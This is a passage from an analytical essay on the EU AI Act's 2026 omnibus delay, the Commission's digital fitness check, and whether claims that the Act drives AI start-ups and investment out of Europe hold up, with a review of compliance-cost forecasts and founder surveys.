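The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, about two months after the interview with Mazzini, as part of a larger digital package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from the rest and hurried it through so that the delay would take effect before the high-risk rules did. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

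The European Parliament and Council of the EU concede part of Erixon's case in the preamble to the omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They say that late standards and late preparations in the member states had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

The delay is sixteen months for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas and twelve months for those in regulated products. This is almost exactly the short pause Erixon had called inadequate.

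Lawmakers did more than stop the clock, however, and some of their other changes deal with problems he had raised:

- A system no longer counts as a "safety component", and so as high-risk, merely because it sits inside a regulated product. Its purpose must be to prevent or reduce a danger to people or property.
- The Commission may switch off particular duties where the safety law for a product already gives equal protection. Machinery leaves the group of products to which the full high-risk rules apply directly.
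- Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, where before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Simplified paperwork and lower penalties now extend to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

These changes reduce the AI Act's overlap with product safety law, but not its overlap with the GDPR, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act, which is the overlap Erixon wrote about. They also leave the definition of AI and the list of high-risk areas in place. White & Case advise companies that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says she thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

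The omnibus did not relax the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that Mazzini had attacked most. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Lawmakers also gave the Commission's AI Office more to supervise, including some systems that model providers build on their own models.

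Lawmakers also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on selling or using AI systems to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Erixon could call this another item that lawmakers added because of a news story, but it is hard to see how a longer general review would have served the victims better.

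The delay also hurts the people the Act is meant to protect. An applicant rejected by hiring software in early 2027 is still protected by discrimination and data protection law, but until December 2027 the software's provider does not have to check its training data for bias or keep the logs that could help prove a case. The effect can outlast the delay, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start lets more systems qualify for this exemption. The preamble says the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the final rules, but people will have less protection during the sixteen months before they apply.

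### A review of all digital law

The digital fitness check comes much closer to what Erixon asked for. The Commission launched it alongside the omnibus proposals. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, it is meant to examine how EU digital laws interact and their combined effect. Erixon's post had called for almost the same review about two months earlier.

It has produced no law so far. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026 with just under 200 submissions, and IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, noted then that the scope of the exercise and the Commission's tools were both unclear. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification,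 implementation and enforcement*. ECO News' *Releasing the handbrake on Europe's growth*, an opinion piece on the Commission's plans, gives the end of 2029 as the date for reviewing all EU law, which is well after the postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

The submissions show little agreement about the purpose of the review. CCIA Europe (2026), the technology companies' trade group, dismisses the omnibus proposals as "limited tweaks" and wants a "fundamental restructuring" of digital law, much as Erixon does. Liberties (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that fundamental rights are not "bureaucratic burdens" and that the EU should enforce its existing laws before it considers changing them. Liberties also asks for thorough impact assessments, the one demand it shares with Erixon.

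The Commission has not always met that demand when deregulating, either. The rest of the digital package would amend the GDPR and the Data Act, two of the three laws Erixon named. The Commission proposed it without a comprehensive impact assessment, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a series of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The site also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the changes would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work.

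The member states agreed their position on this second omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would make it easier to train AI on personal data but keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. Rudl (2026) objects in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the gains for AI training often come at the expense of data protection. Talks in Parliament have stopped because of a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation. For now, companies that train AI in Europe have to follow the GDPR and the Data Act as they stood when Erixon wrote his post.

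## Whether the Act drives start-ups and investment out of Europe

In an Encompass column in April 2026, three months before the omnibus entered into force, Erixon argued that AI companies were already leaving Europe. He says that since lawmakers settled the Act in the spring of 2024, he has kept a tally of European AI companies that moved to other regions because of "Europe's AI overregulation". By March 2026 he had counted 74. He writes that when he mentioned the figure at an event, a man from the German tech scene asked his own network of European start-ups and reported 136 that had left within 18 months because of the Act's complexity.

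Many founders register their business abroad but keep their developers in Europe, whereas Erixon says the companies he describes moved everything. He adds that the head of Siemens had just told Bloomberg that Europe's rules were sending the company's AI investment to the United States.

Erixon explains why officials overlook such losses by citing Frédéric Bastiat, a 19th-century French economist who distinguished the effects of a policy that people see from those they don't. Officials can count the companies that comply with a law, but a company that has moved abroad no longer appears in their figures. Erixon thinks the officials chose not to look for these losses, and he can't remember any EU impact assessment warning that start-ups would leave.

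Erixon's recollection is partly right. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment acknowledges that compliance costs make AI projects "less attractive for companies and investors" and might discourage some small firms from entering high-risk markets. Its chapter on small firms does not discuss whether they would move abroad. But in the same year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with American backing, predicted a "brain drain" of founders, and the Commission publicly rejected its report.

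### Two counts and no list

Outsiders cannot check either count. No list of the start-ups seems to be public, and in the column Erixon does not name any of them, say what they made or where they went, or explain how he learned why each one left.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. The German contact found almost twice as many departures in a shorter period, so either Erixon missed many companies or the two men were counting different things. Erixon blamed AI overregulation in general, which could include data protection law, while his contact blamed the AI Act by name. If the contact asked founders to name companies that the Act had driven out, his question assumed the reason for leaving, and several founders may have named the same company.

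Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) cites an estimate of 1,600 AI start-ups in Europe, including Britain, in 2019. As a share of that total, 74 departures in about two years is 2.3% a year, and 136 in 18 months is 5.7% a year. There are probably many more start-ups now. If their number has doubled, the rates fall to 1.2% and 2.8%.

Some of these companies would have left anyway. If 2% of the 1,600 move abroad in a normal year, to be near customers or investors, then 64 would have left in two years without the Act, and it could explain only ten of the 74 departures. If the normal rate is 0.5%, it could explain 58. Erixon could reply that he has already excluded companies that moved for other reasons, but the strength of that reply depends on how well he established their motives.

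The normal rate at which AI start-ups leave Europe is hard to find. The closest figure covers where founders start companies, not where they move them. eco, the German internet industry's association, cites a report in which 18% of companies with experienced European founders set up in the United States in 2025, almost double the share in 2016. So roughly one in ten were already doing so in 2016, years before the Commission proposed the Act.

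The same report found that founders who consider Europe's rules restrictive are more likely to relocate. This is a correlation, though eco calls it "a direct causal link", and founders who already want to leave may judge the rules more harshly. eco names one person who left, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw and cited strict regulation when he moved to the United States. He was also joining OpenAI, so his case does not isolate the effect of the law.

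Erixon and his contact counted only departures. Some companies move to Europe, and *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (Euronews, 2026) describes one. A single case proves little, but an estimate of Europe's net loss would have to include arrivals.

### What the head of Siemens said

Siemens is the only departing investor the column names. Erixon quotes its chief executive, Roland Busch, as saying that much of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI "will be redirected to the US". *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), a Bloomberg article syndicated in The Star, paraphrases Busch on this point rather than quoting him, and uses the word "directed". "Redirected" suggests that Siemens had planned to spend the money in Europe, but the article does not report that.

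The article also opens by saying that Siemens will put the United States and China first if the EU does not change its rules, a condition Erixon omits. Busch was speaking while lawmakers were still negotiating those changes, so he had good reason to make the threat sound serious.

Siemens had other reasons to invest abroad. Weeks earlier it had held an industrial AI summit in Beijing, and Forrester analysts quoted by All About Industries took the choice of city as a sign of how central China had become to the company's AI strategy. In recent years Siemens has spent about $15 billion on two US software companies, Altair and Dotmatics.

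Busch's criticism is narrower than Erixon's and easier to assess. He objects that the AI Act and the Data Act treat industrial AI like consumer applications and add oversight where sector-specific rules already exist. The final omnibus addressed part of this objection by easing the rules for machinery. It did nothing about the Data Act, though Busch had called treating machine data like personal data "complete nonsense".

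### Leaving before the rules apply

Erixon calls the departures "quite a feat" for a law that was not yet fully in effect. While he was counting them, the Act's bans and staff-training duty took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The high-risk duties were not yet in effect, so a start-up that made hiring software did not have to comply with them when it left.

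But companies plan ahead, so the Act could have driven some of them out before its main rules applied. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) recounts that the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 until, in November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them. A founder who began building hiring software in early 2025 would have expected to launch it under those rules, with no official standards to follow. Investors look even further ahead. In Sifted's report on a letter from founders and investors who wanted to pause the Act, the start-up founder Julia Elf warns that investors "may start avoiding European companies because of the extra risk".

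A venture fund told the organisers of the Hub France IA survey that it had "flipped" its first major investment in a high-risk European AI start-up to the United States, purely because of the risk of such rules. It had done so by late 2022, a year and a half before the Act was adopted. This is good evidence that the prospect of regulation was already affecting investment. However, a flip usually means creating a new parent company abroad, whereas Erixon says he counts only companies that moved entirely.

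It is less clear what a company gains by moving. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that the Act binds providers anywhere if their AI reaches users in the EU. A start-up that moves from Berlin to Boston must still comply to sell hiring software to a German employer. It can avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers. That may suit a company that wants to grow in America first, but such a company also has a commercial reason to move, separate from the Act.

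Erixon could settle part of the question by publishing his list with each company's product and the date it left. If companies left because they anticipated the Act, makers of high-risk systems should have left more often than makers of harmless ones, and departures should have slowed once the Commission proposed the delay.

### The forecasts of what compliance would cost

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced the standard estimate of the Act's costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission ordered. They estimated how much work each of the five planned requirements would add for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Accuracy and robustness was the most expensive requirement, at €10,733, followed by human oversight, at €7,764. The total for all five was €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

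Renda and colleagues expected companies to do some of this work without a law and to get quicker at the rest, which would lower the figure to €18,629 by 2025. A conformity assessment by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000. The Commission's impact assessment gave a much lower estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside assessment where the law requires one. The Commission counted human oversight as a cost for the customer.

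The Center for Data Innovation used the same study to reach a much higher total. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also predicted almost 20% less investment in AI and costs of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system. The €31 billion can be reconstructed from Renda and colleagues' projection that Europe would invest €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025 if the market grew fast, since 17% of that is about €31 billion.

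Renda's institute replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that this calculation applies the cost of high-risk systems to all AI. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, and the study assumed 10%. CEPS also objected that Mueller made no allowance for work that companies do anyway. The total depends heavily on these two choices:

| Share of AI systems with high-risk duties | Allowance for existing practice | Cost to the EU, 2021–25 |
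|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| 35% | No | €11.0 billion |
| 33% | Yes | €8.0 billion |
| 10% | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |

Outside conformity assessments would raise the last figure to €4.4 billion.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors that make up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. CEPS answers that the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not every program a school buys. Even if Mueller were right about the 35%, his method would give €11 billion, about a third of his headline figure.

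He was right to distrust the 10%, though. In the Hub France IA survey, about a third of start-ups thought their main product would be high-risk, and the organisers said the share could be as high as half. The start-ups were classifying themselves under a draft of the Act, and they may not be typical of AI investment as a whole. But if the true share is about a third, the cost is more than three times what the study's assumption implies.

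The forecast of lost investment is less well supported. Mueller does not explain in his summary how he got from compliance costs to a fall of almost 20%. The figure is close to the 17% cost share, so he may have assumed that companies would pay the full cost of compliance out of their AI budgets. ITIF, the American think tank that runs the centre, says the analysis leaves out deterred investment and emigrating founders because nobody can quantify them. Mueller therefore expected companies to leave but did not estimate how many.

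### What a small firm would pay

The figure of €400,000 is misleading, but the problem behind it is real. Mueller reached it by adding €330,050, the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and certifying one product, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. The estimates are for a company with 100 employees and no such system, and they come from an expert on medical software. For a company of 50, Renda and colleagues calculated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. CEPS adds that later products cost less because the company already has the system.

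Very small companies do worse, because about 60% of the costs are the same whatever the company's size. By the study's formula, a start-up with ten employees would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in its first year, more than the average system costs to develop. Much of this is the salary of a full-time employee who looks after the quality system.

The final Act is less demanding than that. Makers of hiring software and most other systems in the eight sensitive areas assess themselves, and without auditors' fees the cost for a company with ten employees falls to about €130,000 to €185,000. The smallest companies may also simplify parts of their quality system, but the cost is still high for a new company. When a Commission official told Tech Monitor that most companies affected already had quality systems, Mueller replied that this showed how the law favours established firms over newcomers. Erixon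 is writing about start-ups, so this reply supports his argument better than the €31 billion figure does.

All these figures are forecasts based on plans from 2021, before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. They also leave out the fees of lawyers and consultants, whom small companies often have to hire. Most of the experts who reviewed the study's estimates in a workshop thought its wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Nobody can measure the actual cost of the high-risk duties until companies have to meet them.

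### What founders say, and where the money is

The Hub France IA survey is the most detailed evidence on start-ups' intentions. A group of AI associations and start-up centres ran it in autumn 2022, questioning 113 start-ups in six EU countries. About half expected the Act to slow their AI development, and around 16% expected it to help their business. Almost three quarters of the 14 venture funds that answered the question thought the Act would make European AI start-ups less competitive.

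The summary says that 16% of the start-ups were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, while the main text says about 12%. The two figures would agree if about 18 companies chose those options, with the first figure a share of the 113 start-ups and the second a share of the 142 answers they gave, since each could choose several. That is a small number of companies, and it combines those that might leave with those that might change their business. Companies that consider moving may also decide to stay. A third of the start-ups had not looked at the Act before the survey, and the organisers were campaigning for a lighter law.

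Later surveys cover regulation in general. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by The App Association, a trade group, in which nearly 60% of small European tech companies said that regulation had delayed their products. In the US, which has no AI Act, 44% of small tech companies said the same. The Act may explain some of the gap of about 16 percentage points, but the gap also reflects other differences between European and American rules.

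*Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI* (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026) reports on a survey of European companies by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Nearly four in ten start-ups said they would consider leaving Europe to grow, as did over half of the fastest-growing ones. AWS sells computing services to these companies and would like lighter rules, but when its regional head, Tanuja Randery, explained why start-ups were reconsidering their location, she said that "they're not getting enough funding here".

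Europe was short of capital for AI start-ups before the Act existed. According to OECD figures in the Hub France IA survey, investors put $207 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. American start-ups received 53% of it (about $110 billion) and European ones 6% (about $12 billion). The EU has since planned a Scaleup Europe Fund with a target of €5 billion, but interface, a European think tank, says the fund is meant for several advanced technologies, including AI. A founder who needs a very large investment therefore has a strong reason to go to America regardless of the Act.

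Computing power is another reason. Yasmin and Sophia name the AI Act among Europe's obstacles, but they also describe severe shortages of energy and grid capacity, while the big technology companies spend hundreds of billions on AI research and infrastructure.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) calls the campaign against AI safeguards a "red herring" and says that start-ups suffer more from the red tape they face when they expand across the single market. The Commission gave a similar reason for proposing the Act. Several governments were considering their own AI rules, and a small company finds it harder than a large one to adapt its product to each country. If the EU repealed the Act, some governments might revive those plans.

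### The hunch and the tally

In the autumn of 2025, Erixon had a "hunch" that changing the AI Act alone would achieve little. About half a year later, he was citing dozens of companies that had left because of the Act. By his own account he had been counting departures since 2024, so new evidence does not explain the shift.

Both statements could be true if the losses are real but small. Europe can lose 74 young companies in two years without any visible effect on its economy, but then the tally is much less alarming than the column suggests.

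Perhaps the Act was the last of several burdens. A healthcare start-up in the Hub France IA survey had already abandoned a tool for predicting how much blood hospitals would need, because their data protection officers had no way to give it the training data. It expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 to certify a second product, which would warn of rising pressure in a patient's brain, as a medical device. The AI Act would add to this, and the founders were seriously considering giving up high-risk work to focus on software for the creative arts. This fits Erixon's view that regulations compound, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also blames a law other than the AI Act. But this doesn't support the hunch, because if the Act is what finally pushes companies out, removing it should persuade some of the next ones to stay.

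The two claims fit together best if the damage is hard to reverse. A company that has moved its staff to America will not come back just because the EU postpones a deadline, and founders who have stopped trusting EU lawmakers may not believe a promise of lighter rules. Erixon comes close to saying this when he writes that he is "not convinced" a less burdensome Act will stop the emigration. But by the same reasoning, his own proposal to replace the Act would bring few companies back, and it would keep others in Europe only if founders expected the next law to be better and to last.
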